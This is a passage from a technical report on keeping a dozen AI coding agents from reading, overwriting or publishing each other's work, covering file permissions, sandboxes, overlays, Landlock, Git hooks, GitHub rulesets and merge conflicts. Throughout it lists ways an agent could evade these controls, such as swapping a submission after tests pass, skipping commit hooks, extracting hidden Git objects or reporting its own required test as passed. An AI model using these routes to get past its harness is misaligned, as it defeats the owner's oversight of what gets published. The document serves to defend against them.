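The AFS file server doesn't fully enforce these rights, though. OpenAFS warns against relying on a dropbox for security because the user's own computer enforces some of the restrictions. The server cannot detect when a program has opened or closed a file, so it lets the owner of a file in a dropbox keep reading and writing it. B2 could submit harmless code, wait for the tests to pass and then replace it.

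The gatekeeper can prevent this by never publishing the submitted file itself:

1. B2 creates a file in /submit.
2. The gatekeeper copies it to a directory that only the gatekeeper can write to.
3. The gatekeeper checks the copy and, if it passes, publishes the copy.
4. The gatekeeper deletes the original.

If B2 edits its file during copying, the gatekeeper may get a mixture of two versions. This doesn't harm the shared area as long as the gatekeeper checks exactly what it will publish. The method also works on ordinary Unix, without AFS.

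Each agent should also log in to AFS under its own identity. All anonymous users share one identity, so any of them could change an anonymous submission. To avoid exposing these files by accident, the server withholds the automatic read permission, which can make anonymous submissions fail unpredictably.

### Giving each agent its own view

Permissions control who can use a directory but leave it visible in the tree, while mounts can leave it out. A mount attaches a tree of files at a chosen path. A bind mount attaches a directory that already exists elsewhere, and it can be read-only even if the original is writable. Linux also lets a process have its own mount namespace, a private table of what is mounted where.

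Root could start B2 in a view like this:

| Path that B2 uses | What is mounted there | Access |
|---|---|---|
| /system | /system | Read-only |
| /shared | /shared | Read-only |
| /work | /lineage/B | Read and write |
| /tmp | A private, empty directory | Read and write |

A3's view has the same four paths, but /work maps to /lineage/A. Neither view contains the other lineage's directory under any name. The same scripts run in every lineage because they always write to /work.

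A read-only mount blocks changes to files even if their permissions allow writing, so it still protects /system if someone accidentally makes a test writable. Giving each agent its own view of the file system can divide storage even among agents that share an account. But the agents must not be able to change their mounts or interfere with processes outside their view. Processes under one account can normally stop each other and may be able to take control of each other through debugging tools.

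jai, a sandbox from Stanford University, combines mounts and accounts in different ways. jai's *Modes* describes three:

- Casual mode runs the agent under the user's own account. The agent can write to the current directory, while changes to the rest of the home directory go to a private layer and most other files are read-only.
- Strict mode runs the agent under a separate account with an empty home directory. The user chooses which folders to add.
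- Bare mode provides the empty home directory but keeps the user's account, for systems where strict mode does not work.

Casual mode prevents most accidental damage but doesn't protect secrets, because the agent can still read nearly everything the user can. Strict mode also protects the user's private files. All three modes hide outside processes from the agent, so it can't stop or debug them.

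The documentation describes one untrusted account for all strict sandboxes, so in strict mode only the mounts and process isolation would separate the twelve agents' lineages, without file ownership as a second barrier. jai's developers recommend a container or a virtual machine where users need strong isolation or face a determined attacker. jai also requires Linux 6.13 or later and a program that runs with root privileges (*Install / Build*), so a flaw in that program could be serious.

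Changing the view also doesn't close files that are already open. jai notes that a command can inherit an open file from outside its sandbox and keep using it. The harness should close such files before it starts an agent.

### Plan 9 name spaces

Plan 9, an operating system that Bell Labs developed from the 1980s, makes separate views of the file system a central feature. Each group of processes has its own name space, which determines what every path refers to. Users can rearrange their name spaces with the bind and mount commands, without administrator rights.

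Plan 9 can also join several directories into a union directory. Suppose /bin holds the system's programs and B2 wants to add its own:

```
bind -a /lineage/B/bin /bin
```

The -a option puts B2's directory after the existing one, so if both contain a program called run-tests, B2 gets the system's version. With -b, B2's directory would come first and B2 would get its own version. The order of the union therefore determines which program runs, as the shell's search list does, and it can cause the same mistakes.

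Plan 9 uses permissions as well as name spaces, so the programs that serve the files still check who the user is. A process that can rearrange its name space can undo the arrangement. Plan 9 lets a process give up the ability to mount anything new, and an agent's harness would have to do this before handing control to the agent.

A union directory also joins only the top level of each tree, and it doesn't make private copies, so if B2 tries to edit a read-only file through it, the edit fails. Overlay file systems make the private copy that such an edit needs.

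### Private layers over a common base

An overlay combines a lower directory tree, which stays unchanged, with an upper tree that records one user's changes. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes the Linux version. Suppose /base/1 is a frozen copy of the accepted project, and root creates an overlay for B2:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/base/1,upperdir=/layers/b2/upper,workdir=/layers/b2/work \
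  /views/b2
```

B2 works in /views/b2, where it sees all 200 source files. At first, every file comes from /base/1. Then B2 edits parser.c:

1. B2 opens the file for writing.
2. The overlay creates any missing parent directories in B2's upper tree.
3. It copies the whole of parser.c there, along with its owner, mode and other metadata.
4. B2's edit changes that copy. From then on, B2 sees the new version, while /base/1 and every other agent's view still have the old one.

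Next, B2 deletes old_lexer.c. The overlay cannot remove the file from /base/1, so it puts a marker called a whiteout, with the same name as the file, in the upper tree. B2 then sees neither the whiteout nor the file below it. A3 can still open the file in its own view.

Overlays save space. Twelve full copies of a 200-file project would contain 2,400 files. If each agent edits ten files, twelve overlays need only the 200 common files and 120 private ones.

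Layers can also reflect how one agent descends from another. An overlay may have several lower trees, so A5 could start with a frozen copy of A4's changes above /base/1 and its own empty upper tree on top. A5 would see A4's version of the project but couldn't alter A4's files. Each of the four agents in lineage B needs its own upper tree, because the behaviour is undefined if two running overlays share one.

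### Permissions inside an overlay

Ordinary permissions still apply in an overlay. Brown compares using one to copying the lower tree, with its owners and modes, and then using the copy. If the gatekeeper owns the base files and their mode is 0640, B2 cannot edit them even in its own view, although the edit would affect only B2's copy.

The base therefore needs modes that let agents write, such as 660 for files and 770 for directories, with `project` as the group. It should sit inside a directory that only root can enter, so that agents cannot reach it directly. The overlay can still read the base, its lower tree, because it uses the rights of whoever mounted it. These modes are safe only while the overlay is the agents' only route to those files.

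### Why the layers still need merging

The base also has to stay frozen. Brown warns that changing the lower tree while an overlay is using it leads to undefined behaviour. The gatekeeper therefore cannot publish into the directory that twelve agents use as their base. It has to create a new one, /base/2, and move the agents to it when they are ready.

Suppose B2 has changed line 200 of parser.c, while A3 has published a correction to line 10. Root then mounts B2's upper tree over /base/2. B2 still doesn't see the correction, because its private copy hides the entire newer file. If the gatekeeper copied B2's file into /shared, the correction would disappear for everyone, so the overlay only delays the lost update.

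Deletions cause the same problem. B2's whiteout still hides old_lexer.c even if C1 has since repaired the file and other code has started to use it.

To combine the changes, the gatekeeper has to compare the original file in /base/1, B2's version and the current version. The comparison shows that B2 changed line 200 and A3 changed line 10. The upper tree contains only B2's version, and it can also include files that B2 never edited, since opening a file for writing can copy it there without changing anything. The owner therefore has to keep each base for as long as any agent's layer depends on it, and use version control or a similar program to merge the results.

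### Landlock and path rules

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access without administrator rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules that list the permitted actions for everything beneath a given directory. Any program that the process starts inherits these rules and cannot remove them. A harness can therefore apply Landlock to itself and then start the agent.

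A policy for B2 could be:

| Directory | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| /system, /shared and /usr | Read files, list directories, run programs |
| /lineage/B | Read, create, change, shorten, delete, move |
| B2's temporary directory | The same as in /lineage/B |

Landlock works in addition to ordinary permissions, so B2 can open a file only if both allow it. Landlock can also separate agents that share an account, since A3 and B2 can have different rules under the same user ID.

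Landlock cannot currently stop a program from changing a file's mode or owner. If A3 and B2 share an account, A3 could set the mode of B2's parser to 000. A3 still couldn't read the file, but B2 couldn't open it until someone restored the mode. With separate accounts, the kernel would refuse A3's attempt. Landlock also doesn't affect files that were already open when the restrictions began.

The rules themselves are easy to get wrong. Permission for a directory covers everything beneath it, and no other rule in the same policy can remove part of it, so allowing B2 to write to /lineage would also let it write to /lineage/A. Salaün recommends attaching permissions as low in the tree as possible. The designer must also list every type of action the policy should control, because listed types are denied by default but unlisted types, with one exception, stay unrestricted.

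Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Before the third version of its interface, for example, Landlock could not stop a process from truncating a file, which can erase all its contents. Salaün advises ordinary applications to use whatever protection the kernel offers. An agent's harness should be stricter and refuse to start if the kernel lacks a restriction that the design depends on.

Landlock rules for an overlay's lower or upper tree do not apply to the combined view, so the policy must include rules for the view itself. Bind mounts are simpler because rules for a directory also apply when it is mounted at another path.

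On Linux, Landlock makes a stronger submission folder possible because it has separate rights for adding, opening, changing and removing files. B2 writes its submission in /lineage/B and then moves it to /submit, where B2's Landlock policy lets it move files in but not open, change or remove them. Ordinary permissions must also let B2 add files to /submit, and the two directories must be on the same mount for the move to work. The file keeps the ACL entry it got in /lineage/B, so the gatekeeper can read it.

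B2 could still change the file after the move if it had already opened it for writing, since the kernel checks permission only on opening. It could also make changes through a hard link, a second name for the same file, kept in /lineage/B. The gatekeeper therefore still has to copy the submission before checking it.

Some products build these rules in. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to run multiple AI coding agents* (2026) states that its OpenShell software gives each agent its own Landlock policy, network and credentials, and that no two sandboxes share any part of the file system. The vendor's description includes no test results. Agents this isolated would need another way to exchange code, such as a gatekeeper that moves it between them.

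### Choosing a combination

For twelve agents on one Linux machine, separate accounts with carefully chosen groups and modes are the best foundation. They take little effort and keep working if a mount goes wrong. Mounting /system and /shared read-only also blocks writes that a mistaken mode would allow. Landlock is worth adding if the harness supports it, particularly when the tools cannot use a separate account for each agent. TLA-Verus gives its prover, reviewer and gatekeeper separate accounts, which shows that accounts can support a full checking process.

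Overlays are useful when the project is large or agents often need a fresh copy. For 200 source files, ordinary copies are simpler and avoid the problems with frozen bases and inherited modes. AFS makes sense mainly for organizations that already run it. Each option needs testing on the actual machine, including with symbolic links, which can send a program to a different file than its path suggests.

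| Mechanism | What it enforces | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix accounts and modes | Different access for each account or group | Directory writers can replace files; owners can change modes | An account for each agent and careful umasks |
| Sticky bit | Only certain accounts can delete or rename a file | Edits to group-writable files | One setting for each directory |
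| Access-control lists | Exceptions for named users and groups | No separate rights to create and delete | Permissions are harder to inspect |
| Andrew File System | Separate rights to insert, write and delete | Authors can still change files in a dropbox | File servers and logins; the same rights for every file in a directory |
| SuCoder's default setup | Protection of the human's files from the agents | Nothing separates the agents | One extra account and sudo access |
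| Read-only mounts and private views | No file changes in protected trees; other lineages out of sight | Files already open; processes outside the view unless isolated | Root access or a sandbox program |
| Plan 9 name spaces | A different set of paths for each group of processes | Users can rearrange them unless they give up that ability | A different operating system |
| Overlay file system | Private edits and deletions over an unchanged base | Conflicts between private versions | Frozen bases, extra mounts and later merging |
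| Landlock | Separate limits on reading, creating, changing and deleting, even under one account | Changes to modes and owners; files already open | Support in the harness and a recent kernel |

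## Enforcing the split in Git and other version-control systems

File permissions protect files on disk, but Git also keeps a database of every committed version of every file, and agents exchange work through it. If lineage B commits its private notes to a repository that A3 can fetch from, A3 can get the notes even though it cannot enter /lineage/B. The designer therefore has to decide which repositories to create, who may fetch from each one and who may write to each branch.

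### Why Git has no private folders

Git stores every file version, directory listing and commit as an object, and gives each object an ID computed from its contents. Each commit points to a listing of the whole project and to the commits before it. When A3 fetches a branch, Git follows these pointers and by default sends everything they reach.

If the shared branch contains a folder called private-b, anyone allowed to fetch the branch gets that folder. Git has no setting that withholds a folder from some readers. Deleting the folder in a later commit does not help, because the earlier commits still contain it.

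The `--sparse` and `--filter` options of Git's clone command save space and time but don't control read access, because whoever clones the repository chooses them and can reverse them. With `--sparse`, Git at first puts only the top-level files in the working directory. With `--filter`, the server leaves out some objects, such as large files, until Git needs them.

Git can also hide whole branches. A namespace gives each lineage its own set of branches inside one repository, and a hidden ref is a branch that Git omits from the list it offers. But the objects of all the lineages stay in one store, and Git's documentation warns that namespaces do not control reading. It describes an attack that A3 could carry out in three steps:

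1. A3 learns the ID of a commit on one of lineage B's hidden branches.
2. A3 pushes a new branch, in its own namespace, that points to this ID. The server already has the commit, so it does not require A3 to send it.
3. A3 fetches the new branch, and the server sends B's commit with its files.

In a second attack, A3 falsely claims to have one of B's files and requests a similar file that it already has. To save bandwidth, the server may send only the differences between the two files, which reveals the parts of B's file that resemble A3's.

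A3 could not guess an ID, because IDs are normally 40 hexadecimal digits long. But nobody treats IDs as secrets, and agents often write them in notes, logs and messages. Git has settings that reject requests for hidden objects, but its documentation warns that a client may still be able to steal them and advises keeping private data in a separate repository.

A private area needs its own repository if other lineages must not read it, even if the restriction lasts only until publication. If they may read it but not change it, one repository with write restrictions is enough. Held-out tests also need a separate repository, or a place outside version control. Credentials should not be in any repository, because every clone would contain a copy.

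In the twelve-agent example, lineages read each other's work only after publication. Each lineage therefore has a repository in its own directory, such as /lineage/A/repo.git, and the gatekeeper keeps the main repository at /shared/repo.git. Directory permissions control who can read each repository.

### Shared checkouts, worktrees and clones

Agents on one machine can work in the same directory (a shared checkout), in worktrees attached to one repository, or in separate clones. These arrangements differ in how much of Git's own data the agents share. In the table, the index is Git's list of what will go into the next commit, and the stash holds changes that someone has set aside.

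| | Shared checkout | Worktrees | Separate clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Current branch and index | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Branches and tags | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Stash | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Hooks | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Configuration | Shared | Shared by default | Separate |
| Object store | Shared | Shared | Separate, unless one clone borrows from another |
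| What one agent can damage for another | Everything, including uncommitted edits | Branches, stashed changes, hooks and settings | Only what it can push |

When agents share a checkout, one agent switching branches changes the files for all of them. If one agent has staged half a function and another then commits, the commit includes the unfinished function.

Worktrees prevent both problems, but according to Git's manual, they still share a lot, including the stash. If A1 stashes its changes, A2 can run `git stash pop` and get A1's changes instead of its own. Git normally won't check out a branch that another worktree is using, but `--force` overrides this. An agent can also delete another's worktree, including uncommitted edits, with `git worktree remove --force`. If the worktree is locked, the agent has to give `--force` twice, which prevents accidents but not deliberate deletion.

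Hooks and settings are a greater risk because they affect commands that other agents run. Git takes hooks from the common directory, so a commit hook that B2 installs also runs when A3 commits, with A3's permissions. B2 could also change the address every worktree pushes to. The owner can allow each worktree some configuration of its own, but Git still reads the common file first.

File permissions can't fix this, because an agent committing from a worktree has to add objects and move branches in the common directory, so its account needs write access there. Worktrees don't restrict reading either. A3 can print B2's committed parser with `git show`, even if A3 has no access to B2's working directory.

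Separate clones avoid these problems, though two clones on one disk may still share storage. When Git clones a local repository, it normally makes hard links to the existing object files instead of copying them, so damage to one of these files affects both clones. Git does not allow these links if another account owns the source, so an agent with its own account has to use `--no-local`, which makes a full copy.

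The `--shared` option is more dangerous because the new clone starts with no objects of its own and borrows them from its source. If someone deletes a branch in the source, Git may later remove objects that the clone still needs, which corrupts the clone. Running `git repack -a` in the clone beforehand copies the borrowed objects into it, so it no longer depends on the source.

Agents from different lineages should have separate clones. Worktrees are reasonable for one agent with several tasks, or for agents in one lineage that already share everything else. Clones take more disk space than worktrees, and an agent doesn't see new commits until it fetches them, but neither matters much for a project of 200 files.

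### Controlling writes on the server

An agent can get around any rule enforced only in its own clone. Git's pre-commit hook can reject a commit, but the agent can skip the hook with `git commit --no-verify` or delete it. The repository that receives the push therefore has to enforce the rules.

Two hooks there can refuse a push. The pre-receive hook runs once and can refuse the whole push, while the update hook runs for each branch and can refuse that branch alone. If all the lineages push to one repository, this update hook limits each to branches with its own prefix and lets only the gatekeeper change the main branch:

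```
#!/bin/sh
# $1 = full branch name, $2 = old commit, $3 = new commit
case "$SENDER:$1" in
  A:refs/heads/lineage-a/*) exit 0 ;;
  B:refs/heads/lineage-b/*) exit 0 ;;
  C:refs/heads/lineage-c/*) exit 0 ;;
  gatekeeper:refs/heads/main) exit 0 ;;
esac
echo "You may not write to $1" >&2
exit 1
```

Git gives the hook the branch name and two commit IDs, but not the sender's identity. The server's login system has to set SENDER, for example with a fixed command attached to each agent's SSH key. The hook can't rely on the commit's author name, because the agent can write any name there. Agents must also access the repository only through Git's network commands, because an agent that could write to the repository's directory could replace the hook.

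The owner should also refuse forced pushes to the main branch. A normal push adds commits to a branch, whereas a forced push can replace its history and drop commits that others have built on. The setting receive.denyNonFastForwards makes Git refuse forced pushes that do this. The owner should turn on receive.denyDeletes as well, or an agent could delete a branch and push a different history under the same name. Both settings apply to the whole repository. If the lineages need to rewrite their own drafts, the update hook can instead protect the main branch alone by checking that the new commit descends from the old one.

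Many projects keep tests and build scripts in the same repository as the code, so they also need rules about paths. A hook can list the files that a push changes and reject the push if any of them is protected:

```
git diff --name-only --no-renames "$old" "$new"
```

Without `--no-renames`, Git may list a moved file only under its new name, so an agent could move a test out of the protected folder unnoticed. A new branch has no old commit, so Git passes the hook an all-zero ID, and the hook has to compare the new commit with the main branch instead.

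GitHub, which hosts Git repositories, has settings that provide similar controls. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, a ruleset can cover every branch whose name matches a pattern, and the owner can let chosen teams, roles or apps bypass it. To reserve a prefix for lineage A, the owner can block everyone from creating or updating matching branches and put only A's team on the bypass list.

Push rules can block changes to chosen paths. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) gives the example of protecting the workflow files that control continuous integration. GitHub's push rules apply to every branch and fork of a repository, but they are available only for private and internal repositories. GitLab also has push rules, which check branch names and file names against patterns.

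GitHub's coding agent can push only to branches whose names begin with copilot/, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* adds that the agent can access only the repository where it is opening a pull request. The prefix rule protects the main branch, but a single prefix doesn't separate one agent's branches from another's, so the twelve agents would need at least three prefixes.

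### Blocking a write or requiring approval

Some rules keep a change out of a branch altogether, while others let it in once someone approves it or a test passes. The table is based on GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

| Rule | Effect | How a change can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict updates | Blocks | From someone on the bypass list |
| Block force pushes | Blocks | From someone on the bypass list, or by an ordinary push |
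| Restrict file paths | Blocks | From someone on the bypass list |
| Require a pull request | Requires a proposal | Without any approval, unless the owner also requires reviews |
| Require reviews | Requires approval | With approval from anyone who has write permission |
| Require code-owner review | Requires approval | With approval from one listed owner of each file |
| Require status checks | Requires a reported pass | With a pass reported by anyone who has write permission, unless the rule names an app |

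The last row is easy to overlook. On GitHub, write permission covers the whole repository, so an agent that can push to its own prefix can also report that a required test has passed. The owner can prevent this by naming the gatekeeper's app as the only accepted source of that result. Similarly, B3 can approve B2's pull request in review if both have write permission. GitHub partly guards against this with its own coding agent by not letting the person who requested a pull request approve it.

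Code-owner review lets the human owner choose the reviewers for each path, in a file called CODEOWNERS. The order of its lines matters, because the last matching line applies:

```
/build/    @human-owner
*.sh       @lineage-b
```

The human owner is meant to review everything in /build. But the second line also matches /build/test.sh, so lineage B can approve changes to that script. Swapping the lines fixes this.

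GitHub's *About code owners* describes several mistakes in a CODEOWNERS file that remove protection without blocking anything. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, assigns no owner if the named user doesn't exist or lacks write permission, and ignores the whole file if it reaches 3 MB. The file itself also needs an owner, or one agent could propose new reviewers and another could approve the change.

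B2 could get a pull request approved and then add a commit that the reviewer never saw, and the approval could still stand. GitHub can cancel approvals when the changes in a pull request differ from those the reviewer saw, but the owner has to turn this on. GitHub can also require signed commits, and its own agent has signed its commits since 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). A signature helps show who made a commit, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it.

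A push rule should block agents from changing tests and permission rules, because only the owner should change them. Changes to build scripts should require approval instead, because agents often propose useful ones. A push rule would be too strict for build scripts, since it applies to every branch and would stop an agent from pushing even a draft.

GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) describes how to exempt chosen paths from a rule. In its example, the owner blocks a type of program file everywhere except in one build tool's folder. An owner might also be able to block all paths and exempt only the source folder, which would deny access by default. The feature is in public preview, so anyone planning to rely on it should test it first.

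None of this works if an agent has administrator access, since administrators can edit or delete rulesets.

### Subversion, Perforce and Gerrit

Subversion and Perforce can make a folder private, which Git can't. In both systems, a central server keeps the history, and each user downloads only the folders they need. The server can therefore check the user's permission for each path.

In Subversion, the owner lists these permissions in a file:

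```
[groups]
project = a1, a2, a3, a4, b1, b2, b3, b4, c1, c2, c3, c4
lin-b = b1, b2, b3, b4

[/shared]
@project = r
gatekeeper = rw

[/lineage/B]
@lin-b = rw
gatekeeper = r
```

Lineages A and C can't read /lineage/B, because Subversion denies access unless a rule grants it. The w permission covers creating, changing and deleting files. Subversion has no separate permission to submit work for approval, so the gatekeeper would have to collect finished work from each lineage's folder. The rules apply only to users who connect through the server, so agents must not have direct access to the repository's files.

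Perforce uses a table with more levels of access:

```
open   group  project     *  //depot/shared/...
write  user   gatekeeper  *  //depot/shared/...
write  group  lin-b       *  //depot/lineage/B/...
read   user   gatekeeper  *  //depot/lineage/B/...
```

The "open" level lets agents read and edit files and store a proposed change on the server, but not submit it to the shared version. This is close to the publish permission in the access matrix. A line whose path starts with a minus sign, as in `-//depot/lineage/B/...`, removes access that earlier lines granted, so the order of the lines matters.

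Gerrit is a code-review server for Git, and its permissions apply to branches instead of folders. According to Gerrit's *Access Controls*, an administrator gives rights to groups, never to individual users. A right can cover one branch or every branch with a given prefix. Gerrit's *Access control documentation* describes a pattern that gives each user a personal prefix, such as refs/heads/sandbox/b2/ for agent B2.

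Gerrit's most useful feature for agents is that it separates the right to propose a change from the right to write to a branch. A push to refs/for/refs/heads/main creates a change for review without altering the main branch. Gerrit's suggested permissions let contributors read the branches, push only to addresses that begin with refs/for/, and vote from −1 to +1 on changes. In Gerrit's usual setup, a change needs a +2 vote to be merged, and the owner could reserve that vote for the gatekeeper.

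Group membership and inheritance can widen these rights by accident. According to Gerrit's *Access control*, a user in several groups can use the widest voting range granted to any of them, so adding A3 to a second group could let it cast a +2. Projects also inherit rights from a common parent, so a broad read right there could open lineage B's private project to everyone.

| System | Smallest unit for read permission | Smallest unit for write permission | Separate right to propose a change |
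|---|---|---|---|
| Git with server hooks | Repository | Branch or path | Only if the hooks provide one |
| GitHub | Repository | Branch or path | Pull requests |
| Gerrit | Branch | Branch | Pushes to refs/for/ |
| Subversion | Path | Path | No |
| Perforce | Path | Path | The "open" level |

Private work is safer in a separate project than behind Gerrit's read permission, because Gerrit uses the fetch and push protocols covered by Git's warning about stolen objects.

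Subversion or Perforce would suit a team that needs many private folders with different readers. For three lineages, separate Git repositories achieve the same result with less change. CORAL, SwarmResearch and TLA-Verus are all built on Git, so a designer would have to adapt their methods to use them with Subversion or Perforce.

### Publishing a change from lineage A

Suppose A3 has corrected line 10 of parser.c. Publishing the correction follows the same pattern as in TLA-Verus, except that the gatekeeper fetches the work from the lineage's private repository.

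| Step | Identity | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A3 | Fetches the main branch and commits the correction in its own clone | The kernel lets A3 read /shared but not write to it |
| 2 | A3 | Pushes a branch to /lineage/A/repo.git | The kernel confirms that A3's account belongs to lin-a |
| 3 | A3 | Runs the submission command with the branch name and commit ID | The server confirms that A3 may publish, and logs the account |
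| 4 | Gatekeeper | Fetches the branch into a repository that only the gatekeeper can write to | The commit ID matches the one submitted |
| 5 | Gatekeeper | Examines the changes | They affect no protected path and contain no secrets |
| 6 | Gatekeeper | Merges them with the current main branch in its own copy | There are no conflicts |
| 7 | Test account | Builds and tests the merged version | The tests pass |
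| 8 | Human owner | Reviews the merged commit, if it changes a path that needs approval | The approval names the exact commit ID |
| 9 | Gatekeeper | Pushes the merged commit to the main branch | The hook confirms the gatekeeper's identity and that no commits would disappear |

The commit ID links these steps. Git computes it from the commit's contents, so A3 can't alter the commit after submitting it without changing the ID. A3 can push more work to the same branch, but the gatekeeper won't publish it as part of this submission.

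The gatekeeper has to search every commit in the submission for secrets, because a merge publishes the branch's whole history. If A3 committed an access token on Monday and deleted it on Tuesday, the final files no longer contain the token, but anyone who fetches the main branch after the merge can recover it. Combining the submission into one new commit keeps the intermediate versions out of the main branch, but the new commit then needs a record of A3's contribution.

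The gatekeeper should fetch from lineage A's repository but never run other Git commands inside it. Agents can write to that repository's hooks and configuration, and could use either to run a program under the gatekeeper's account. Fetching is safer by design. For example, one Git setting makes a server run a chosen program when it prepares objects for a fetch, but Git ignores that setting in the repository's own configuration.

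In step 7, the test account can't read the answers in /hidden, so the gatekeeper supplies the inputs for the tests that use them and compares the outputs itself.

If the main branch changes between steps 6 and 9, the push fails, and the gatekeeper goes back to step 6 to merge and test again. Handling one submission at a time avoids most of these repeats.

On GitHub, an app can act as the gatekeeper. The owner blocks updates to the main branch and puts the app on the bypass list. This rule should have its own ruleset, because a bypass covers every rule in the same ruleset. A second ruleset, which the app can't bypass, can block force pushes and deletions so that a fault in the gatekeeper can't erase the branch's history.

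## Preventing agents from overwriting each other's work

Git rejects a normal push that would drop commits from the main branch, but files that agents edit outside Git have no such protection. For example, the four agents in lineage B share a directory that all of them can edit, so one agent can erase another's work by saving a file.

### How an update gets lost

Suppose parser.c is in that directory, and each save gives it a new version number. B3 is fixing a bug on line 10 while B2 is speeding up line 200.

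| Step | Action | Version on disk | Line 10 | Line 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 reads the file | 7 | Faulty | Slow |
| 2 | B3 reads the file | 7 | Faulty | Slow |
| 3 | B3 saves its corrected copy | 8 | Correct | Slow |
| 4 | B2 saves its faster copy | 9 | Faulty | Fast |

B2 unintentionally restored the fault in line 10 by saving its whole copy of version 7, which still contained it. Neither agent gets an error, and B3 may already have reported the correction as finished. File permissions can't prevent this, because both agents have permission to write to the file.

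Agents are prone to overwriting each other's work because they may read a file, spend many minutes on other files and tests, and only then write to it. Rewriting the whole file, or restoring it from an earlier copy, erases any changes other agents made in the meantime. An editing tool that replaces one passage in the current file avoids this particular loss.

### Merge conflicts and clean merges that break

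If B2 and B3 had edited the same line in separate clones, Git would have reported a textual merge conflict and kept both versions.

Changes that merge cleanly can still fail together, as with the renamed function that stopped a program from building. Some of these failures don't show up in the build either. Suppose A3 changes the parser to count lines from 0, while C1 writes error messages in another file, assuming that the parser counts from 1. The merged program builds, but every error message gives the wrong line number, and only a test that checks those numbers will reveal the error.

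| Failure | Warning | What happens to the work | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | None | One change disappears from the current version | Refusing writes based on old copies |
| Textual merge conflict | From Git | Both versions survive | Careful resolution, then tests |
| Clean merge that breaks | Only if a build or test fails | Both changes survive but do not work together | Tests on the merged version |

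Carelessly resolving a merge conflict can cause a lost update. If B2 resolves a conflict by keeping its own version of the whole file, Git records a valid merge and accepts the push, even though the merge discards B3's correction.

### How often edits overlap

Suppose each of the twelve agents edits 5 of the 200 files, chosen at random. Two agents avoid each other only if the second picks all five of its files from the 195 that the first left alone. The probability of that is:

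(195 × 194 × 193 × 192 × 191) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.88

Any two agents therefore have about a 12% chance of editing the same file. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so about 8 pairs should overlap. Twenty-four agents would form 276 pairs, and about 33 would overlap. If the twelve agents edited ten files each instead of five, each pair's chance of overlapping would rise to about 41%, and about 27 pairs would overlap.

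Real edits cluster in heavily used files, so they overlap more often than random edits would. Suppose six of the twelve agents must also add a line to a file that lists the project's modules. Those six form 15 pairs, all of which now overlap. About 6 of the other 51 pairs overlap by chance, so this one file raises the total from 8 to about 21. The number of overlapping pairs in a file grows roughly with the square of the number of agents that edit it.

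An overlap does not always cause a conflict, because two agents may edit the same file at different times or in different places. The calculation also leaves out conflicts between files, such as the one over line numbers.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents into their target branches. Git reported textual conflicts in 29,609 of them (27.67%). The typical conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

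The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, because Git does not preserve conflicts resolved before a merge, so the conflict rate for all agent pull requests could be quite different. Some pull requests had stayed open while the target branch changed, and the conflicting change may have been a person's work. Ogenrwot and Businge had no comparable figures for human pull requests and did not look for changes that merged cleanly but failed when combined.

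The rate ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI Codex. Codex submitted 69% of the sample, so it largely determined the average. The two agents may have worked on different kinds of projects, so the gap doesn't show that one is more careful than the other.

The conflict rate varied more clearly with size. Among the smallest tenth of pull requests, with a median of 2 changed lines, 9.9% had conflicts. The rate was nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines and levelled off at 32% to 33% between 46 and 185 lines. Keeping pull requests small probably helps, but mainly if they are very small.

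### Claims and locks

The oldest way to avoid conflicts is for an agent to reserve something before working on it. The reservation can be a claim, which is a notice that other agents should respect, or a lock, which the system enforces by blocking all other agents.

The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler for Carlini in February 2026 claimed tasks by writing text files, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a folder called current_tasks. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its own, pushed the result and removed its claim.

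These claims stopped agents from working on the same task, but agents still edited the same files. Merge conflicts were frequent, though Carlini reports that the agents could handle them. He gives no count of conflicts or of mistakes in resolving them.

The arrangement worked while the agents had hundreds of independent failing tests to choose from. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. Compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so the agents all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, which made 16 agents no more useful than one. Carlini doesn't explain how the fixes disappeared from a Git repository. Git would have rejected an outdated push, so the agents may have discarded each other's fixes while resolving conflicts.

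Carlini solved the problem by dividing the task. A new test program randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and further runs could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

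Locking files instead of tasks would prevent lost updates directly, but it has costs of its own:

- A lock on parser.c makes B3 wait even if B2 is editing a different function, and B2 may hold the lock while it thinks or runs tests.
- If B2 holds parser.c and waits for lexer.c while B3 holds lexer.c and waits for parser.c, neither can continue. Agents can avoid this by locking files in a fixed order, such as alphabetically.
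- If B2 crashes, its lock stays in place, so locks need an expiry time. But B2 may only have been slow. If it resumes after B3 has taken over the lock, it can still save an old copy.

A standard remedy for the last problem is for the system to number each lock it issues and refuse any write that carries an older number than the current one. The system has to check the number at the moment of writing, which a text file in a folder can't do.

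### Isolation followed by merging

Agents with separate working copies, such as clones, worktrees or overlays, can't overwrite each other's files. But they have to combine their work later, and by then each may have spent hours building on assumptions that the others' changes have made false.

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested a system called CAID, in which a manager agent works out which parts of the code depend on which and divides the work among several engineer agents. The manager gives closely connected files to the same engineer and holds back each task until its dependencies are finished.

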